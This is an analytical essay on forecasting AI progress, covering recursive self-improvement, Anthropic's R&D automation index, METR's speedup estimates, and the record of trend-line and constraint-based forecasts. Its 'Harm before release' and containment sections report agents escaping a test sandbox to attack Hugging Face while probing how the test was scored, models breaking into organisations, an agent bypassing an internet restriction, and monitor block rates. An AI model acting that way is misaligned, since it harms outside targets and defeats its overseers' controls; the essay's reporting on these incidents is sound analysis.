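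Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. Many people call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for anything from AI that helps its developers a little to AI that designs its successor alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the term and asks whether progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. It calls this self-sustaining acceleration.

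In their basic model, with all outside inputs held fixed,

dA/dt ∝ A^m

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and m combines two effects. Past discoveries usually make new ones harder to find, which lowers m. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which adds to the research effort and raises m. The table shows how the time it takes A to double changes with m.

| m | Time for each doubling | Result |
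|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the one before | progress slows down |
| 1 | the same as the one before | steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter than the one before | self-sustaining acceleration |

In the last row, if the first doubling takes a year, the formula gives infinite efficiency in less than eight years. No physical process can become infinitely efficient, so m would have to fall at some point. In industries from farming to semiconductors, m has been well below 1, which is why steady progress there has required more and more research.

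### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength by multiplying three quantities: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much improved algorithms raise capability, and how much capability adds to research effort. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

They assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort again, raising it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

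Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and surveyed staff said Claude made them four times as productive. From this, the best estimate Cunningham and colleagues can make is that productivity rises about 9% with each point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

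At 9%, the strength of the loop is a little under 0.6, so each improvement leads to a further one about 0.6 times as large, which leads to another, and so on. If the strength is L, the total improvement is 1/(1 − L) times the original one. A loop below the threshold could therefore still more than double the pace of progress in the long run, as long as companies keep adding researchers and computing power.

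The 9% figure could be wrong in either direction. The reported fourfold gain is probably too high, and it refers to people's work, only one of the inputs to research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the newest models may add more per point than the early ones did. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration very loose. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

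### What has happened inside Anthropic?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. In September 2026, the company began publishing its own measure, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

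Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages.

Despite that rapid rise, Anthropic found in September that its progress had not shown a sustained twofold acceleration. The two results are compatible because, even if the tasks that Claude led had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, the work would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. The share of work that AI leads can therefore rise a long way before the overall pace doubles.

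Estimates of Anthropic's speedup have since risen. The company estimated 1.5-fold or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and 1.7-fold in the documentation for the later Haiku 5.5. METR estimated 1.9-fold in November, a higher figure partly because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR's wider range, which allows for more than statistical error, is 1.3-fold to 3-fold, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

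METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It says 1.9 may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and seldom contributes on its own. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. A person who works much faster may still have to wait for computing power or colleagues.

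METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI helps. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the company's heavy redactions of METR's report by saying the details could help competitors go faster too.

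### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam argued in September that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at a rapidly increasing rate, is not imminent. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons. AI can still automate only short pieces of research. Each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last. Further acceleration would take exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign that progress had sped up.

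Diminishing returns are his best argument, and other economists have reached similar results. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop is below the threshold.

His point about short tasks is weaker, because AI can speed up research considerably without doing whole projects. METR (2026) made a similar criticism in its May review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of Anthropic's models. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

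Whether progress has sped up depends on the models and dates compared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which of several curves best predicted held-out data, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. But it attributes the change to reasoning models, so this isn't evidence that AI was improving itself. Since late 2024, the best public models have gained points on Epoch AI's index at a steady rate. Even thezvi, a newsletter writer who thinks full self-improvement may be less than a year away, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent acceleration is hard to see without unreleased models. Naam's claim was a fair reading of public data in September. METR's later evidence makes it doubtful for Anthropic, but doesn't cover the rest of the industry.

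### What could slow the loop down?

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues consider how AI might develop from human-level systems to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems more capable than large organisations of people. They describe recursive improvement as one of four routes, alongside larger models, new kinds of AI and large groups of cooperating agents. They expect frictions to bend any runaway growth into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite. No one yet knows when growth would level off, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. An eventual limit would offer little reassurance if it came only after a thousandfold improvement.

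The need to run experiments is one likely friction. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects an explosion, argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that AI is good at, because computers can check the results. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. But if half of a project's time goes into waiting for experiments to finish, making the other half 50 times faster would only about double the pace. Experiments also took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so the company couldn't simply run 50 times as many. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model an extreme case of this friction, in which progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments.

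Better algorithms may also be of little use without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company has more compute. Some evidence points this way, since recent algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. But researchers may have looked for such algorithms precisely because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply, they might look for others.

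Agents may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks only low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, enough to pay people for roughly another 4%. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This is good evidence that the models were weak at improving something experts had already optimised, but it doesn't show how they would do on a problem few people have worked on.

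The result could be a growth spurt, in which AI quickly improves some parts of the process until the remaining parts limit further progress. A shortage of training data could also limit progress, although Genewein and colleagues think models may get around it by learning from their own practice.

METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

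Even a lasting acceleration might be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI needs only the narrow ones to keep speeding up its own development. It could improve quickly at coding and mathematics, because computers can check the answers, but much more slowly at nursing or management. A forecaster who saw the capability curve steepen would therefore still need to check which capabilities the tests covered.

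### Could AI build its own chips, power stations and robots?

AI already helps fund its own expansion. Better models bring in more revenue, which companies spend on more computing power to build better models. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model and show that it can contribute to self-sustaining acceleration even if the research loop is too weak to sustain it alone. Investors strengthen the economic loop by lending against future revenue, and would weaken it if they lost confidence.

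Money can't quickly relieve every constraint. Making more gas turbines, for example, requires new factories. AI could shorten the wait by designing simpler turbines or finding faults in a production line, but it would also have to do the physical work to remove the delay altogether.

Robots could eventually do that work, but someone has to make them first. Suppose manufacturers make 100,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. After eight years they will have made about 25 million, equal to less than 1% of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. Robots could speed this up by making more robots. But if all the robots and their factories needed five years to produce as many again, the total could double about every three and a half years at best, even with each new robot joining production immediately.

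A better control program can improve every existing robot overnight. For example, a warehouse robot that could handle only boxes might learn to handle loose objects without new hardware. But there would still be too few robots to build power stations on the scale that rapid AI growth requires.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (the amount of hardware combined with the efficiency of the algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth of 1.5-fold in hardware performance per dollar, 2.5-fold in investment and 3-fold in algorithmic efficiency. They leave robotics and regulation outside the report's scope, so the factor of 2.5 assumes that somebody can keep building chip factories, data centres and power stations fast enough. If investment stopped growing, the other two factors would give growth of about 4.5-fold a year, which is less than half the rate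 but still very fast.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Old software often makes organisations slow to change, and AI is becoming good at replacing it. One example from Genewein and colleagues is a 500,000-line program that AI helped translate into another programming language in less than two weeks. An agent that could do the same for a hospital's booking system would remove one of the larger costs of adopting AI. It could also write the training materials and answer employees' questions.

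Falling costs would also help. Even if costs fall only by a factor of four each year, as Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate, a firm that can't justify an AI project now might easily be able to later.

Adoption can therefore come suddenly. Noahpinion argues that technologies usually spread through an industry once they become useful enough to adopt, and then quickly raise its productivity. Studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines support this. If AI becomes useful enough in many industries at about the same time, a forecast based on the slow years before that would miss the change, as it would have with driverless taxis. If this happens at widely different times across industries, the whole economy will change gradually even though each industry changes quickly.

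Anthropic should find it easier than almost any other organisation to use AI to remove obstacles to its adoption, because it builds the models, its staff are experts, and Claude writes most of its new code. Yet when code became faster to write, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic can automate some of that review. A hospital has less freedom to do this, because doctors remain legally responsible for their decisions however good the software is.

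There is little sign yet that AI is speeding up its own adoption in ordinary firms. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That forecast could easily be wrong, but their reports of no effect so far are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is already removing the barriers to its own use.

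### Harm before release

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated the following month and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

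At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* also lists the hacking of an Australian government website, and cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of cases of model behaviour that an outside evaluator might consider problematic. That number is a poor measure of the harm, since it may include many minor cases, but the confirmed break-ins show that AI can do harm before it is widely used.

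None of the constraints on diffusion would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It didn't require a customer to buy the model, a firm to reorganise or a regulator to approve its use. The agents needed enough computing power for a test, which every leading developer has. Limits on total computing power therefore do little to prevent such incidents, although they can reduce how many agents run at once.

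The incidents show that AI can do at least some kinds of harm before it is widely used, but they don't show that such harm can grow to any size. A model needs targets it can reach over a network, and the damage depends on how well people have protected them. Harms that require laboratories, materials or large numbers of people also face physical constraints.

### Why capability is the better early warning for security

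A harm that a single group can cause doesn't depend on average use. If N groups have access to a dangerous capability and each has a probability q of causing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)^N

when the groups act independently. With q at 0.1%, the chance is about 1% for 10 groups and 63% for 1,000. Yet 1,000 groups are far too few to show up in a survey of AI adoption. By the time adoption data showed anything, the damage would probably have been done.

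The effect on employment, by contrast, depends on how many firms use AI, for how much of their work, and how much labour it saves them. A government that planned retraining around the best model's score could spend money years too early or on the wrong occupations. The number of working hours that involve AI and hiring by age and occupation are much better guides. Capability is still useful for guessing which occupations to watch next.

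In security, capability tests can give warning before a model is misused. If a test shows that a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, its developer can restrict access and give defenders time to fix them. Many such warnings will be false alarms, in that nobody would have misused the model. False alarms are acceptable if the response is a delay of a few weeks, but less so if the response is to withhold a useful model for years.

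The score has to measure the relevant ability. A general index may barely change when a model becomes much better at attacking computer networks, and a model can score well in mathematics without posing much threat. The test also has to come early enough, because a developer's own agents can cause harm during training or testing. METR's investigation of Anthropic covered three new models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. All three were still unreleased in November, so a curve of public models would have missed them.

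### Can limits outside the model contain it?

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a capable AI system isn't necessarily a powerful one. They define power as a system's ability to change its environment, which depends on what people let it do. A company can limit an agent's access to the internet, monitor what it does and require a person's approval for risky steps. The agent's potential targets can improve their defences. These measures are outside the model, so they can work even if nobody fully understands or controls what happens inside it.

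The July attack partly supports them. The agents could reach Hugging Face because the barrier around the test failed, and a better one would have stopped them without making the model less capable. Anthropic's three break-ins also came from tests that people had set up badly. Hugging Face, the target, made the attack public days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI was also able to respond by pausing some of its training (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

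But OpenAI had more expertise and a stronger reason to contain its agents than most organisations will ever have, and it still failed. On 20 September, after the company had tightened its controls, an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. This caused much less harm than the July attack, but it shows how hard it is to keep such limits working as models improve.

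Limits also have to hold across a very large number of actions. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before it takes effect. According to Mint, it examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. That is more than 21,000 blocked actions. If all of those were dangerous and the monitor missed 1% of dangerous actions, about 200 got through. Many of the blocked actions were probably harmless, so the true number may be much lower, but we can't tell from the count of blocked actions how many dangerous ones the monitor missed.

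Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability alone doesn't determine the harm, but they are wrong if they expect external limits to hold reliably without much better engineering than the leading companies managed in 2026. A security forecast therefore needs to estimate both when a model will be able to cause a given harm and how likely the barriers around it are to fail. Capability tests help with the first estimate. The best evidence for the second comes from deliberate attempts to break the barriers and from full reports of the incidents in which they broke.

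## Have trend lines or models of constraints forecast better?

Trend lines have predicted the cost of technologies that are improving well, and AI test scores fairly well a year ahead. They did badly at predicting computers' electricity use, where a model of the equipment and its efficiency did much better. Neither method has much of a record on social effects such as employment, and the best-known forecast of that kind was wrong. Few forecasts have reached their target dates and can be compared with what happened.

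### The past costs of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested simple extrapolation on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. For each one, they picked a past date, measured how fast the cost had fallen over the previous five years, and assumed it would keep falling at that rate. Repeating this for every possible date gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

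The forecasts for up to 11 years ahead had no significant tendency to be too high or too low. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, though few of the records are long enough to test this.

Individual forecasts could still miss by a lot. In the basic version of the model, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and the unit is the technology's usual yearly variation, squared. The τ in the brackets comes from new surprises, which add up over time. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the slope wrongly, and it grows faster. Solar panel prices usually vary by about 15% a year around their trend. With five years of data, a typical ten-year forecast would therefore miss by a factor of about 3.2, and with 33 years of data by about 1.7. The actual squared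 errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because fast years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond added one number to allow for that, the model matched the errors at nearly every distance.

When a forecast covers a longer period than the data behind it, most of the expected error comes from estimating the slope. METR's faster trend in time horizons began in 2023 or 2024. If AI trends behave like technology costs, which nobody has tested, more of the error in a forecast for 2030 will come from misjudging today's slope than from future surprises.

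Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen reliably over the whole record. One of these was nuclear power, which became much more expensive. Somebody forecasting in 1970 could not have known which technologies would stay in the sample. Expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for decades. The test is good evidence about technologies that are already improving steadily, but it doesn't help much in recognising them in advance.

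### Does adding an input improve the forecast?

Wright's law is a simple way to add a physical input to a forecast. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so a forecaster also has to estimate future production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Wright's law with a plain time trend and found that Wright's law did only slightly better. When one method missed by a lot, the other usually missed in the same direction.

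The two methods agree because production of a successful technology usually grows at a steady rate for decades. If cost is proportional to production^(−b) and production grows at a rate g, cost falls at the steady rate b × g, which is a time trend. The forecasts differ only when production growth slows.

The capability curve has the same problem. Time horizons and OpenAI's computing power grew steadily over the same years, so trend lines against time and against compute fit the past data about equally well. The time trend's success so far therefore can't show that it would hold if compute growth slowed.

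### How assumed limits made solar power look expensive

Climate policy relies on large computer models of the energy system and the economy, which project how much of each energy source the world will build and what it will cost. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 on the average projection and at least $54 on the most optimistic one, but it cost about $20.

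The modellers knew about Wright's law, and many of the models included it. Without further limits, though, such a model may add an implausible amount of solar power at once, because its calculations include the fall in cost that comes from building more. To prevent this, the modellers limited how quickly solar power could expand and set a floor on its cost.

Suppose solar power costs $100 a unit, each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, and the modeller sets a floor of $50. After six doublings the cost should be about $26, but the model still shows $50. At that price solar may be unable to compete with gas, so the model also projects less solar production, which makes the high cost look reasonable. Real costs repeatedly fell below the floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for using floors, and point out that they always bias projections in the same direction, toward higher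 costs.

Way and colleagues found the same bias in the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation, and governments used the projections to plan. This weakens any reply from the modelling teams that they were exploring scenarios and never meant to forecast. Experts who gave their own estimates also underestimated how fast costs would fall, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. In November 2025, pv magazine's *The future arrived early* reported that solar panels and batteries were still improving faster than projected.

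A 2010 forecast that used Wright's law to predict the cost of solar power in 2020 was far more accurate than the models of the time. Way and colleagues also got good results when they tested the method's cost forecasts on past data for solar power, wind and batteries, but they gave it the true figures for later production. The tests therefore don't show that anyone could have predicted how many panels the world would build.

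The detailed models did better on mature fuels such as oil and coal. Real shortages also occur. Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper?* describes how scarce polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, pushed prices up in early 2021. The shortage interrupted the fall in solar prices but did not end it.

The mistake was to treat a guess in the model as a physical fact. A five-year wait for a gas turbine is a better constraint than a floor cost because manufacturers' order books show it. But assuming that the wait will still be five years in 2032 is also a guess.

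### The prediction that computers would use half of America's electricity

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that it was reasonable to expect half of the American electric grid to be powering the digital economy within a decade. They estimated that computers already used about 13% of the country's electricity and expected the number of devices to keep growing rapidly.

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the figures that year and found that Mills had overestimated the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. He had assumed, for example, that a personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times what typical machines used. The laboratory later estimated that all American office and network equipment used about 2% of the country's electricity in 1999. In 2023, data centres used about 4.4%.

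This is strong evidence against careless extrapolation but weaker evidence against trend lines in general, because Mills and Huber had no reliable series of measurements to extend. They also paid too little attention to how quickly the electricity needed for each unit of computing was falling, an error that better data on the number of devices would not have corrected.

In a 2020 paper in *Science*, Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues counted the world's servers, storage and network equipment and estimated how much power each type used. They found that the amount of computing in data centres rose about 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use rose only 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh. Electricity use per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year because servers became more efficient, operators ran more programs on each machine, and work moved to large data centres that needed less power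 for cooling. Studies that extended older trends in electricity use, or scaled it up with internet traffic, had suggested that it would at least double.

According to the IEA, data centres used roughly twice as much electricity in 2024 as in 2018, so anyone who had extended the flat trend of the 2010s would also have been badly wrong. Masanet and his colleagues had warned that known efficiency gains could offset only about one more doubling of computing. Their method is better than a trend line in electricity use because it forecasts demand and efficiency separately, but it still needs a good forecast of demand.

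### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

American hospitals now want more radiologists than ever. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year and that average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. By then, regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had expanded its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's forecast. Hinton told the newspaper he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

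His forecast of capability was partly right, since software matches specialists on some narrow tasks under test conditions. His mistake was to infer the effect on jobs from that capability. Most products detect only a few conditions and can do worse in a hospital whose scanners or patients differ from those in the training data. Insurers and regulators still expect a doctor to take responsibility for the result.

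Radiologists also spend only 36% of their time reading images, according to one study that Mousa cites, and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors. If software did all the reading and the other work grew in proportion to the number of scans, a 56% rise in scans would be enough to keep every radiologist busy. Cheaper and faster reading makes such a rise more likely, because doctors order more scans.

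A model of the profession would have produced a better forecast than Hinton's, but his forecast wasn't based on a trend line either. He inferred how many people an employer would need directly from what a system could soon do, and many people make the same inference when they share the METR chart.

### Experts underestimated AI benchmarks

Forecasts of AI test scores have more often been too cautious than too optimistic. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. It later checked their forecasts on four AI questions, three about benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and one about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists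 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030.

The same advance in language models caused all four errors, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. But they show that good general forecasters, and many specialists, expected too little progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. The institute's demanding definition requires a system to beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its researchers think recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating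 progress. Their warning is fair for the near term, but those results can't show whether the 2050 forecast is wrong.

A younger group did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who forecast results for the end of 2025. Most of them were junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

| Question | Late 2024 | Median forecast | Outcome |
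|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion (August) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
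| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks and wrong by 20 points on Cybench. Some of those who explained their Cybench forecasts departed from the existing trend because they thought the test was hard, or that companies would hesitate to publish high scores for fear of scrutiny. These informal constraints made the forecasts worse, as the modellers' floor costs had for solar power.

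People who expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast scores a year ahead about as well as those who expected it later. Accurate one-year forecasts are therefore weak evidence that someone is right about the next decade.

### Revenue, spending and the inputs to AI

The forecasters' trend line underestimated revenue. Many assumed growth of two- to threefold a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, though even threefold growth from the correct one, $6.4 billion, would have produced only $19.2 billion. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI’s most important number* that growth continued in 2026, with OpenAI's annualised revenue passing $40 billion in August, three times the figure a year earlier.

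Financial analysts build much more detailed models, and their forecasts have also been too low. S&P Global (2026) reports that between March and August analysts raised their forecast of the manufacturer Micron's revenue from memory chips in the 2027 financial year by 50%, and compares this with the repeated increases in forecasts for Nvidia in 2023. Part of the reason was a shortage of memory, which raised prices, so the constraint on supply increased the seller's revenue.

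Investment in data centres was easier to predict. In February 2026 Epoch AI extended the trend in spending by the largest cloud companies and projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the actual figure was $156.1 billion. The forecast was off by less than 1%, but the quarter was already half over and the companies announce their spending plans in advance.

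Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy provides the best test of a longer-term forecast based on inputs. She estimated when AI could transform the economy by projecting how much companies would spend on training, how much computing a dollar would buy and how fast algorithms would improve. A review by the writer Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, finds that she was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%.

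Over five years, improving by 30% a year makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, while improving by 200% a year makes them 243 times as efficient, a difference of a factor of about 65. Her estimate, which she had said was the number she was least sure of, came mainly from an older image-recognition task on which most of the easy gains had already been made. So a model of inputs can get the physical quantities right and still forecast capability badly, because an error in the least certain input can outweigh good forecasts of all the others.

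### How AI 2027 has done

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* combined a capability curve with forecasts of compute and revenue. The group's unusually detailed review of its own forecasts, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

That number depends heavily on how they combine the results. It gives each category equal weight. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew as expected. The categories did very differently:

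- **Test scores.** The scenario had models solving 85% of SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
- **Time horizon.** METR's 80% horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central version of the group's model, but at 66% of the pace on the chart they had published, which contained an error.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Company value.** The scenario's leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October.
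- **Help with AI research.** AI sped up research much less than predicted. One of the graders explained in an exchange on the newsletter Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level.

The authors graded their own work, but they published every prediction and the errors they found. Their revenue forecast for 2026 was again too low. They predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion, but Anthropic had reportedly passed $65 billion by the end of July.

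The group has since stopped relying on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon, if any, would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers. They now also extrapolate revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) nearly reversed the earlier verdict. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they took METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. They now think that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, even the one among them with the earliest forecast gave such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

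Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion that month. The length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success in the company's real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend would imply. Both comparisons can be correct, because one is about the pace of progress at Anthropic and the other is about reliable work at OpenAI. But METR's estimate for Anthropic is very uncertain, and at the low end of its range the scenario would not be running early. It is too soon to count 2026 as a success for either side.

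*AI 2027* says more about technology than about politics, which may have helped its score. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* made many forecasts about both. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found that most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had held up by May 2026, but the American government had not taken over the leading AI companies or created a coalition of democracies, and it had loosened export controls instead of tightening them. Some of the deadlines are still to come. Dubach also counts the forecast that power would be the main constraint as a success, which is generous because AI data centres have kept expanding rapidly. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), by another grader, rated three major predictions as on track, four as impossible to settle yet, and one as wrong, the prediction that openly published models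 would fade.

### How few cases there are

| Quantity | Method with the better record | Resolved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a steadily improving technology | Trend line or Wright's law | 53 technologies, plus the solar projections |
| AI benchmark scores | Trend line | Five tests over one year, four questions from 2022 |
| AI companies' revenue | Neither, most forecasts were too low | About two years |
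| Spending on data centres | Trend line, over a few months | One quarter |
| Computers' electricity use | Model of equipment and efficiency | Two episodes |
| Employment in a profession | Neither has had a proper test | One famous failure |

Only the first row has enough cases for statistics, and it contains no measure of what AI can do. The AI forecasts come mostly from 2025 and 2026, when investment grew extraordinarily fast, which favours forecasts that extend a steep trend line. We can't tell from them how trend lines would do in a year when money or electricity ran short. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts and of independent checks on influential models among the field's main weaknesses.

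Even a long record can be hard to interpret. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. A 48% success rate would be excellent if each prediction had a one-in-five chance of coming true, but poor if each was nearly certain. Without a probability for each prediction, readers can't judge how good the record is.

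## How can a forecast include physical and social constraints?

A forecaster can estimate separately how much work people want AI to do and how much the available computing power allows, take the smaller estimate, and subtract the time people spend checking the results. Finding good numbers and judging which limits will still hold on the forecast's target date are much harder than the arithmetic.

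Sarma and colleagues conclude that no model with validated numbers yet connects technical capability to social change. Existing methods each cover part of that connection. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the connection between computing power and economic growth. *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) maps the feedback between AI's growth and what might stop it. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines which tasks a firm would save money by automating.

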